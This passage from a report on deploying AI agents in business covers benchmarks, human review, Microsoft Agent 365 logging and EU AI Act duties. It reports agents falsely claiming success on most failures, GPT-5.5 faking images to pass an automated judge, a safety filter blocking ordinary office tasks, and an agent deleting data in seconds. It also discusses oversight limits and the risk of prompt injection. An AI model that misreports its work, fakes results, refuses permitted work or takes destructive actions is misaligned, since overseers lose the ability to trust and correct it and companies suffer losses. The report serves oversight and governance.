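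The business functions that agents find hardest also change as models improve. When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July, finance was the hardest function, and agents achieved about a third of its objectives. The best model now completes more finance tasks than sales, support or personnel tasks. The July figure is an average over many models, while the newer result is for the best model alone, but a company that rejected agents for finance because of the July results would have reason to reconsider.

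The most worrying result from April concerns what agents reported. Shepard and Salimans found that Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. For Opus, 100 tasks would give about 10 real successes and 65 false ones. If the agent also reported all its real successes, only 13% of its success messages were true:

```
real successes:   9.9
false successes:  90.1 × 0.72 = 64.9
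true share:       9.9 / (9.9 + 64.9) = 13%
```

Better models make reports of success more reliable, even if they misreport failures just as often, because they fail less. If an agent completed 53.9% of tasks and still reported success on 72% of its failures, 62% of its reports of success would be true, and an employee who relied on them would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Agents typically failed in ordinary ways. An agent searched once, found nothing and gave up, or assumed that data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Given a list of twelve emails, it handled some correctly and then reported the job as done. Software can catch the last mistake by counting the emails, without analysing their content.

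Companies usually adopt least privilege for security, but giving Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer tools also helped it complete more work. It completed 9.6% of the tasks when it had to search all the APIs, 12.8% with Zapier's simpler tools, and 14.3% when it had only the tools the task required.

A model's own safety filter can interrupt business work too. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, the filter blocked steps in ordinary office tasks, and a second model, Opus 5, took over in 260 of 657 tasks. A company that uses such a model needs a fallback and should test the model and its fallback together.

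### Freelance projects and a research institute's own work

Anthropic's table lists a November 2026 score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big AI worker ranking") by the Chinese outlet 新智元. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

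The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an index that measures the share of projects in which human evaluators judge an AI agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026.

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models received 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

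In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although those two led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

A company can't use either result to predict how often its own workflow will succeed. The Remote Labor Index consists of one-off commissions, most of them unlike accounts work, and the agent doesn't have to work inside a client's permission systems. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation with demanding editors. A company that automates supplier invoices runs the same few steps thousands of times, chooses work that agents do well, and can put a person at the difficult points, all of which raise the success rate. But neither test includes expired tokens, hostile invoices or lost replies, which lower it.

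A company can measure its own agent's error rate by running the agent in a copy of its systems on old invoices whose correct treatment it knows. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without an error, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would handle all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result holds only for the model and tools the company tested, and only while new invoices resemble the old ones.

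### How companies check agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed study of agents in use, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or being piloted. Finance and banking, technology, and corporate services were the most common fields.

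Most of these agents took few steps before a person intervened. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% reported at most ten steps, and 47% reported fewer than five. The supplier-invoice agent would fit this pattern, since it waits for the buyer in step 4 and for the clerk in step 7. AutomationBench tasks require much longer unsupervised work. Opus 4.7 averaged 12.6 rounds and about 30 tool calls per task, with no person to consult.

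The interviews help explain the short runs. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a predefined structure. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks, in that order, and makes its own decisions only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, in an isolated environment with automated tests.

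Several teams also limited the harm a mistake could cause. One agent investigates faults in running systems but can only write a report, which an engineer reads. Another proposes a repair, and an engineer carries it out. More than half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who are easier to warn and more likely to notice an error than customers.

When asked how they evaluated their agents, respondents could choose several answers:

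| Method | Share of 31 respondents |
|---|---|
| A person checks the output | 74% |
| Another language model judges it | 52% |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% |

The 74% in the first row is the share of respondents who used human checking (23 of 31), not the share of outputs that people checked. With only 31 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The answers cover both testing during development and checks on live work.

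Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. In two of the systems, the judging model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, experts would never see the mistakes the judging model makes with high confidence.

The Remote Labor Index shows the risk of relying on an automated judge alone. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an automated judge that it had calibrated on older models. The judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Checking an invoice is easier,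 but a judge that reads only the agent's summary still can't discover that the entry in the accounting system is wrong.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with correct answers, and relied instead on comparisons between versions, users' complaints and monitoring. Building such a set can take months, and some errors appear only much later. The insurance team, for example, learns of a mistake when a payment fails to arrive or a patient's approval is delayed. Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow that depended on the old model's behavior, so a model with a better benchmark score may not work better in deployment.

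The sample has biases. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and most interviewed teams were in the Americas. They looked for deployments that had reached real users, so the sample largely excludes agents that companies tried and abandoned. Developers may also overstate how carefully others check their agents. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which would show what reviewers do as well as what developers report.

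The study is also old for this field. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and the best models of late 2026 can work alone for much longer, so the figure of ten steps has probably risen. The reasons for stopping, such as an irreversible payment or an answer only an expert can judge, depend less on the model.

### Approving each step or watching the whole

More recent evidence on supervision comes from coding. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions through its API and its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

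New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's article on the data, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted more, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study.

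Resilient Cyber cites an approval rate of 93%, which could be a sign of the consent fatigue that NIST warns about. But reviewers could approve 93% of requests whether or not they read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful reviewer might reject those ten and 60 others that were unhelpful. A tired reviewer might reject 70 at random. Both approve 93% of the requests, but the tired reviewer approves about nine of the ten harmful ones.

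The other explanation is that users learn when they need to check on the agent. They stop approving routine steps, watch the work as a whole and step in when something seems wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

That support is weaker than it looks, because the interruption rate can rise even if users make the same number of corrections. A user who approves each step can reject a bad one at the prompt, but after switching to automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The two groups may also consist of different people, since those who reach 750 sessions are likely to be skilled developers who liked the product from the start. And because step-by-step approval is the default, some new users may not have found the other setting.

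On balance, the figures fit a deliberate change in how people supervise the agent better than fatigue alone. They don't show that the new method is safe, because Anthropic counted how often people intervened, not how many harmful actions they caught or missed. Anthropic infers that current models can handle more autonomy than users allow them. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells the agent and more autonomous agents mean more use of its models.

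How well human monitoring works depends on how fast an agent can cause harm and whether anyone can reverse it. Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between two messages from the user, last less than about 45 seconds. The longest, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and interrupt it. A developer can usually restore earlier code after a bad edit, but seeing a bank transfer go out does not reverse it once it has settled.

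For the supplier invoice, that suggests keeping the approval gate on the payment and having someone review the other steps in a sample of finished runs. Some of the teams in the production study already require approval at critical steps in systems that deal with outsiders.

A company can also test whether its reviewers are too tired to catch bad requests, which is especially important where the law requires human oversight. It can add a few test requests that should be rejected, such as a payment to a changed bank account, and block them from taking effect. If a reviewer rejects nine out of ten, the review works most of the time. If she approves most of them, the company should send her fewer requests or show her better evidence rather than add another approval step, which would only lengthen the queue.

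## Microsoft Agent 365: registering agents and reconstructing what they did

Before a company can review an agent's work, it has to know that the agent exists and who is responsible for it. Microsoft Agent 365, which Microsoft has sold since 1 May 2026, combines a register of agents with tools for controlling them. *Agent 365* (Miller, 2025) describes it as a set of features from several Microsoft services. The most important feature for this purpose is Entra Agent ID, which creates accounts for agents in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. Agent 365's main rivals include Okta for AI Agents, ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, Workday's Agent System of Record and SAP's agent hub.

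Microsoft (2026) reported that customers had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November. According to Microsoft, agents built with its own tools are added to the register automatically, so the total probably includes many small assistants that people made once and forgot. The total also doesn't show how many agents are missing from the register.

### One agent from creation to retirement

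Suppose the pump manufacturer builds its invoice agent in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. According to Microsoft, the agent shares one identity with every other unpublished agent in the project until the developer publishes it. If the developer is also testing a travel-expenses agent in the same project, a log entry under that identity could have come from either agent. The invoice agent gets its own identity when it is published.

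That identity has no password or key of its own. The credentials belong to a blueprint, a template from which a company can create several agents, and each agent relies on the blueprint to obtain its tokens, according to Microsoft. Agents also inherit permissions granted to the blueprint. A company can therefore easily set up ten similar agents, but a thief with the blueprint's credentials could act as all ten.

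Every agent needs at least one sponsor, whom Microsoft defines as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about whether to keep it. An owner looks after the technical side. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts payable could be the sponsor and an IT engineer the owner.

The agent then needs access. An administrator can bundle group memberships, API permissions and Entra roles into an access package with an expiry date. If the package runs until 30 June, the sponsor gets a warning beforehand and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If she does nothing, the agent loses access when the package expires. The package can give the agent access to the accounting system's API, but it can't enforce the company's 50-euro limit on price differences.

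If the sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to her manager. The register still lists a responsible person, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. A company could ask the new sponsor to confirm within a month that the agent is still needed.

The sponsor can disable the agent but can't switch it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. That makes sense because stopping an agent is urgent more often than restarting one. Stopping every agent in the company is harder. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three separate policies: one for agents with their own identities, one for agents with user accounts, and one for employees who sign in to agents. It advises administrators to test the policies first without enforcing them, which a company should do before an emergency. Microsoft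 also warns that disabling agent identities may make some of its products fail or fall back on ordinary service accounts, which lack the special tracking for agents.

Microsoft is previewing an inactivity policy for agents that nobody remembers to retire. It notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An agent used only for the annual accounts would lose its access every year before its next job, so the company would have to exclude it from the policy.

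Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to an agent's user account, if it has one, when the agent is deleted. *Agent 365 Identity* states that the account is deleted too, but Microsoft tells administrators in an FAQ that it stays in the directory, unable to sign in, until somebody removes it by hand. Another Microsoft page used to contain a note asking the engineers which was right. Administrators should therefore check the directory after deleting an agent.

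### Acting for an employee or under its own identity

Microsoft supports both delegated access and agents with their own identities. For the invoice agent, the choice has these effects:

| | Agent acts for the clerk | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Only what both the clerk and the agent may do | What the company has granted the agent |
| Log entry | The clerk's account, with the agent's identifier in some logs | The agent's identity or user account |
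| When the clerk leaves | The agent can't renew its access once an administrator disables her account | The agent keeps its access |

With delegated access, Microsoft lets an agent use refresh tokens to continue long-running work under a user's authority. The agent could therefore schedule a payment while the clerk is on holiday, and the log would contain her name. If she left the company, invoices would go unprocessed until another employee connected the agent.

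An agent with its own identity avoids that interruption, but the clerk's departure doesn't prompt anyone to check the agent. The agent can also have a user account with a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart. Suppliers could then write to it directly, which is convenient but also gives strangers an easy way to attempt prompt injection.

The distinction also affects Entra's access policies, because a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts for an employee. Entra evaluates the employee instead. A company that uses such a policy to block high-risk agents may therefore leave the clerk's agent running.

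### What Microsoft's logs contain

Matt Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, reconstructed a test in which an agent identity sent an outsider an email with the subject "Here is your invoice". Graeber, who wrote the analysis for the security company Red Canary, needed three logs:

1. The email log contained the sender's account, the agent's identifier, the recipient, the subject and the time, 15:27:05. The network address in the entry belonged to Microsoft, so it didn't show where the request came from.

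2. The log of Microsoft's API had a matching request identifier and token identifier. It supplied the real network address.

3. The sign-in log had the same token identifier. It supplied the agent's name, Agent001, and the permissions in the token. Two further fields together indicated that the agent was acting for Graeber. Microsoft provides no single field for this, so Graeber had reproduced each kind of sign-in to learn how the entries differ.

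Sorting the entries by the log's general time column could have misled an investigator. Entra created the sign-in record at 15:26:45, but that column lists it at 15:28:55, almost two minutes after the email. The request had also turned off saving a copy to the sent folder, so an employee looking through the mailbox might have found nothing.

The entries don't prove that a model was involved. They list the sending program as PowerShell, a tool for running scripts, which Graeber apparently used to send the email. Any program that obtains a token for an agent identity looks like that agent in the log. An auditor who wants to know whether a model chose to send the email needs the agent's own record of its model calls.

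Finding such entries takes some preparation because Microsoft files agents' activity under the same categories as that of ordinary applications and users. Microsoft says the audit log's `agentType` field marks agents, but the API log doesn't distinguish them, so an investigator has to join it to the sign-in log. Microsoft also warns, in *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, that alert rules written before agents had identities don't match the new values.

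### Agents on other platforms

Microsoft quickly expanded its support for agents from other companies' platforms in 2026. In June, according to Microsoft, the register could import agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, but an administrator had to press a button to update the list. In November, Microsoft began giving Entra identities to agents from eleven platforms, including those of Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected to finish in December. The feature is still in preview, and its capabilities vary by platform.

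A company may be able to see an imported agent but not control it. For example, if a Salesforce agent reads customer records with permissions that Salesforce manages, disabling the agent's Entra identity would cut off its access through Entra, but the company would have to test whether the agent also stops inside Salesforce. Entra also limits other vendors' management platforms to 250 agents per blueprint when those platforms work without a signed-in user. The limit doesn't apply to Microsoft's own tools, Foundry and Copilot Studio.

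The connections need powerful credentials. Under the June instructions, connecting Bedrock required a key that could run and delete agents as well as list them. Connecting Salesforce required API access and a refresh token, the same kind of standing access that thieves stole from Drift. In November, Microsoft introduced connections without stored secrets for supported platforms, which reduces the risk of such a theft. Okta needs only read-only permission to list agents when its register imports them, but that permission doesn't let it stop an agent.

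An agent can be listed in Agent 365 without its actions being visible there. Microsoft's list of partner products has separate columns for registered and observable agents. On platforms with activity data, an administrator can see what the agent was asked, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. For the supplier invoice, that could include a call to schedule the 11,400-euro payment and a reply accepting it. The clerk's approval and the bank's confirmation would still be in the payment platform.

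### Agents nobody registered

According to Cloud Wars, a page in Agent 365 can also find agents on employees' Windows devices and apply controls to them, using Microsoft's security and device-management software. This doesn't cover an agent on an employee's private laptop, or one on a rented server that reaches a platform with an API key. The platform's own list of keys and connected applications is a better place to look for these, because every agent needs a credential to connect.

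Control of older agents has been another gap. Heil wrote in *Microsoft Agent 365* in May that the product did not effectively control autonomous agents, unregistered agents or existing Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft has since begun moving the Copilot Studio agents to Entra identities, with automatic migration from September.

A registered agent can still act outside the register's control. Listing PocketOS's coding agent in Agent 365 wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the Railway token had no link to an Entra identity. The ticketing platform's API key in the invoice example has no such link either. Agent identities can't use single sign-on through Entra's sign-in pages, so an agent may need a separate account on a platform with no suitable API.

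### Auditing the supplier invoice

A year after the pump-parts payment, an auditor asks why the company paid 11,400 euros and who agreed to it. To join the five platforms' logs with the agent's own record, she needs eight fields:

| Field | Example from the invoice run | What she can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | `inv-4711-02`, repeated on every platform | Which messages and entries belong to this invoice |
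| Person | The clerk whose access the agent used | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, version 14, with its model and instructions | Whether an agent or a person acted, and whether a later version has the same fault |
| Tool call and parameters | `schedule_payment`, 11,400 euros, account and date | Whether the agent requested a wrong payment or the platform processed it wrongly |
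| Policy decision | Allowed under version 3 of the price rule | Whether the check ran, and with what limit |
| Approver | The clerk, on the payment platform | Whether anyone reviewed the payment |
| Result | Accepted, with the payment's number | Whether the request took effect |
| Time | 14:06:31 UTC | Whether the approval came before the release |

The run identifier matters most when similar work overlaps. If the supplier sent two invoices for 11,400 euros on the same day, the amount, supplier and date wouldn't show which of the buyer's replies belonged to which payment. A shared identifier would link each reply to its payment, provided the agent's software creates the identifier and the model can't change it.

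The log needs separate fields for the person and the approver, even when they are the same employee. If the payment platform records only the clerk's name for both the request and the approval in step 7, the auditor can't rule out that the agent used her token to approve its own request. The company can prevent this by excluding approval from the token's scope and requiring the clerk to sign in herself to approve. The log should show whether the approval was made through her own sign-in or with the token.

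If a payment's result is missing, the auditor cannot tell whether the payment went through, just as the agent cannot after a timeout, so she has to check the payment platform or the bank statement.

Versions matter because an agent's behaviour can change from one version to the next. Suppose version 14 asked the buyer about every price difference, but an engineer then changed the instructions so that version 15 accepts differences below 5%. Both versions have the same Entra identity, so if the log records only that identity, an auditor who finds an unexplained price rise can't tell which instructions the agent had.

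### How OpenTelemetry helps

OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard that MCP's maintainers recommend for logging, has conventions for AI that give some of these fields common names. It represents a piece of work as a trace, made up of spans for individual operations such as a model call or a tool call. All spans in a trace share a trace ID. In abridged form, the span for the payment might contain:

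```
trace_id               4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736
gen_ai.operation.name  execute_tool
gen_ai.agent.name      supplier-invoice
gen_ai.tool.name       schedule_payment
gen_ai.tool.call.id    call_07
```

With common names, one search can find every payment request, even if the company's agents come from three vendors. The company can add its own fields for the policy decision, the approver and the run identifier.

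The trace ID is sent in a request header, so the trail stops at the payment platform if the platform ignores the header or doesn't show the ID to customers. The agent's software should therefore also put the run identifier in a field that the platform keeps, such as the payment reference.

Engineers usually use OpenTelemetry to find faults, and two of their common habits don't suit an audit. They often treat each short burst of activity as a separate trace, so a run that waits four days for the buyer may continue under a new trace ID. They also often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and with a 10% sample the company would have no trace for about nine in ten payments.

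### How much to record

A complete log would contain suppliers' bank details, employees' messages and everything the model read. For the financial-report workflow, that includes the payroll. An engineer who is allowed to read the log but not the payroll could look up a colleague's salary there, much as readers of Cloudflare's support tickets could find customers' credentials.

The conventions for AI make recording prompts and tool parameters optional, partly for this reason. But a company that omits them can't establish whether the agent asked for 11,400 or 12,400 euros. A reasonable compromise is to record the fields that determine the action, such as the amount and the payee's supplier number, and to refer to the invoice by its document number instead of copying it. Passwords and tokens should never enter the log.

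Some companies store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself, so that an auditor can later check whether the value has changed. This works for a long document but does little to protect an amount of money. There are only 10 million possible amounts up to 100,000 euros, counted in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as readers of the log don't have the key.

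The log also records how employees work. The times of the clerk's approvals show how long she spends on each payment, which could reveal consent fatigue but also lets a manager track her working speed. The company should decide in advance who may see these records and for what purpose. It should also decide how long to keep each type of record, since the auditor in the example arrives after a year, while the full prompts may be useful only for a few weeks of fault-finding. The law may also require the company to keep some logs for a minimum period.

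### Models as possible insider risks

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat AI models as they treat employees with access to important systems. He reasons that any capable actor with such access, malicious or not, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings the way they can trace a conventional program's behaviour to its code. Companies should therefore limit and observe models from outside, and they remain responsible whatever assurances a model's provider gives.

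Companies already apply much of this to employees, including separate identities, limited privileges, activity logs and barriers between systems. Nadella adds that important outcomes should not depend on a single model, and that models should not verify their own work. Every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read but nobody can alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

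Nadella also wants models to expose their reasoning, but doesn't consider it dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful. An audit trail should therefore record actions separately from stated reasons. Logs can confirm what an agent did but not why, as with the PocketOS agent's "guess". An agent's explanation is still worth keeping because it may help an investigator find the right message, but the record should label it as the model's output.

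Using another model as a checker doesn't fully solve this. Nadella warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another.

Models differ from employees in two ways that strengthen the case for controls outside the model. The risk of being fired or prosecuted deters some theft by employees, but a model faces no comparable penalty. An employee's mistake also usually affects only one office, whereas a thousand companies may use the same model, and a single planted sentence might mislead it in all of them. Controls designed for employees, such as a quarterly review of access rights, may therefore be too slow.

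Microsoft sells these controls, but its own product doesn't yet clearly meet the standard for stopping a model mid-task. After an administrator disables an agent in Entra, a token it already holds may keep working until it expires, usually 60 to 90 minutes after it was issued. Some Microsoft services can use continuous access evaluation to reject a token early, but the sign-in record shows that the token in Graeber's test didn't use this feature. To stop a payment run at once, the manufacturer would also need a switch in the program that executes the agent's tool calls, and someone at the payment platform to cancel any payments the platform has already accepted.

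## The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework: duties of a company that deploys agents

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a binding law on the sale and use of AI systems. It also covers companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically on AI agents. Neither settles who pays when an agent causes a loss, which depends mostly on contracts and general law.

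### Providers, deployers and the purpose of a system

The Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority" in its professional work. If the pump manufacturer buys a finished agent, the vendor is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer.

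"Putting into service" includes a company's own use. If the manufacturer builds its agent in Microsoft's Foundry and runs it under its own name, the manufacturer is both provider and deployer, even if it never sells the agent.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those the provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or as a safety component of certain products. The Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy", so a program that only suggests a ranking can be high-risk, while an agent that makes payments by itself might not be. The 2026 amendment lists agentic AI among the technology codes for the bodies that assess systems, but adds no separate duties for it. Autonomy matters mainly after a system is classified as high-risk, because human oversight must then match the system's level of autonomy.

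### The invoice agent and the applicant agent

The invoice agent can send 11,400 euros to the wrong account, yet Annex III has no entry for bookkeeping or supplier payments. The high-risk duties therefore don't apply to it. Two lighter rules do:

- The company must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the Act has stated that this doesn't mean guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.
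- People must know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date and assigns the duty to providers. If the manufacturer built the agent itself, it has to make sure that the agent's emails to suppliers disclose this.

A new use can change the classification. If the manufacturer used an AI system to evaluate the clerk's performance from the times of her approvals, that system would fall under Annex III, which also covers monitoring workers.

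Now suppose the manufacturer receives 240 applications for a technician's job. A second agent reads them on the recruitment platform, checks the personnel system for earlier employment, ranks the applicants, and emails invitations and rejections. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that employment is one of the Annex III areas. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The applicant agent is unlikely to qualify, because it evaluates individuals and the Act excludes systems that profile people from the exception.

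*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a recruiter makes that decision. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily avoid the high-risk classification either. According to Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI classification*, the draft guidelines treat agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" as one system if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. One agent that reads applications, a second that scores them and a third that sends rejections would count together.

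Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an office agent marketed for all kinds of work counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent choosing job candidates. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

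### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for recruitment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including recruitment
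- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys

The amendment left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged. A system already on the market or in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The manufacturer could therefore start using its applicant agent in November 2027 and have none of these duties in 2028. The exemption may not last long for an agent, because vendors often replace models and tools, and the amendment doesn't specify whether a new model is a significant design change.

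The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company whose agent rejects applicants without human involvement could breach it today.

### Logging across three platforms

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of an applicant agent has to work out which events serve the three purposes.

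Suppose the agent confuses an applicant with a dismissed employee of the same name and ranks the applicant 180th. The recruitment platform logs that the agent opened her application, the personnel system logs that it opened a record, and the email platform logs the rejection. All three entries look normal, so to find the error an investigator needs the agent's own log, with the identifiers of both records, the score, and the version of the model and its instructions.

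Article 12 applies to the high-risk system, not to every platform it uses. It doesn't require a shared run identifier across the three platforms, so a company that wants one has to build it or demand it from the agent's vendor.

### Human oversight and the stop button

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

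A safe state is difficult to achieve across several vendors. Suppose the recruiter stops the agent after it has passed 150 rejections to the email platform, which has sent 90 of them. If the button only halts the model, the other 60 will still go out. The system must also cancel the waiting messages and show which applicants have received a rejection. Disabling the agent's identity may not cut off its access immediately, because its access token may keep working for an hour or more.

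The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list but can't unsend the email, so the approval gate belongs before the emails. The gate also has to show more than a rank. If the recruiter sees only "180th" and an approve button, she can't tell that the agent looked up the wrong person, however carefully she reviews the list.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page contains the deployer's duties. For the applicant agent, the main ones have these consequences:

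| Duty | In the recruitment workflow |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Connect the agent only to platforms and functions the instructions allow |
| Assign competent, trained overseers with authority | Choose a recruiter who can overturn a rejection and stop the work on all three platforms |
| Ensure relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Decide which fields of the personnel system the agent may read |
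| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend it if necessary | Collect warnings from all three platforms, including complaints in the mailbox |
| Keep logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Export the agent's log before the vendor's system deletes it |
| Inform the people affected | Tell applicants about the agent, and also tell workers and their representatives if employees can apply |

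The six-month minimum for keeping logs can conflict with a product's default settings. Microsoft's Payables Agent, for example, keeps prompts and responses for only 20 days. A recruitment product that did the same would delete much of the evidence well before six months had passed. The company may keep logs for longer than six months, but data protection law may limit how long it can keep information about rejected applicants.

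The duty to report a "serious incident" covers accidents and also infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the agent systematically rejected older applicants, the company might have to inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. The company would need to compare results across many applications to notice the pattern, because each rejection could look reasonable by itself.

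### When the customer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways in which a deployer takes on the provider's duties.

**Rebranding.** The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can assign the duties differently.

A company makes a **substantial modification** when it changes a high-risk system in a way the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and the change affects compliance or the intended purpose. Connecting a purchased screening product to the company's mailbox doesn't count if the provider planned for such connections. But if the provider assessed a product that ranks applicants for a recruiter, and the company lets it reject the bottom half automatically, that is probably a substantial modification because it removes the oversight the provider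 relied on.

The company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, for instance by setting up a general office assistant to screen applicants. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the similar example of a third party putting a chatbot to a high-risk use.

In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until the guidelines appear, a company that adds tools to a high-risk agent should ask the provider to confirm in writing that the provider's assessment covers the new tools.

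Becoming the provider is expensive because the company must then prove that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The original provider must help by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and by giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A manufacturer that ignores such a clause would have to document a model and tools it didn't build, without the original provider's help.

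### Who must supply another vendor's logs?

The provider and the deployer must each keep the agent's logs that are under their control. The provider's duty is in Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Neither duty clearly covers the email platform's record of a rejection, because the platform, not the agent, creates it. Nothing in Articles 12, 14 or 26 lets a deployer demand that record from the platform's vendor.

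The closest provision is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the recruitment platform's vendor supplies the MCP server through which the agent works, it arguably supplies a tool, and the agreement could include the server's logs. It is less clear whether the requirement covers an ordinary email service that the manufacturer has used for years and now connects to the agent.

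The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But the agreement is between the provider and the supplier, so a deployer benefits only indirectly. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, and the exemption would cover many MCP servers written by volunteers. A deployer therefore needs its own contract with each platform, specifying which log entries it can export, how quickly, and how long the platform keeps them.

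### Singapore's framework

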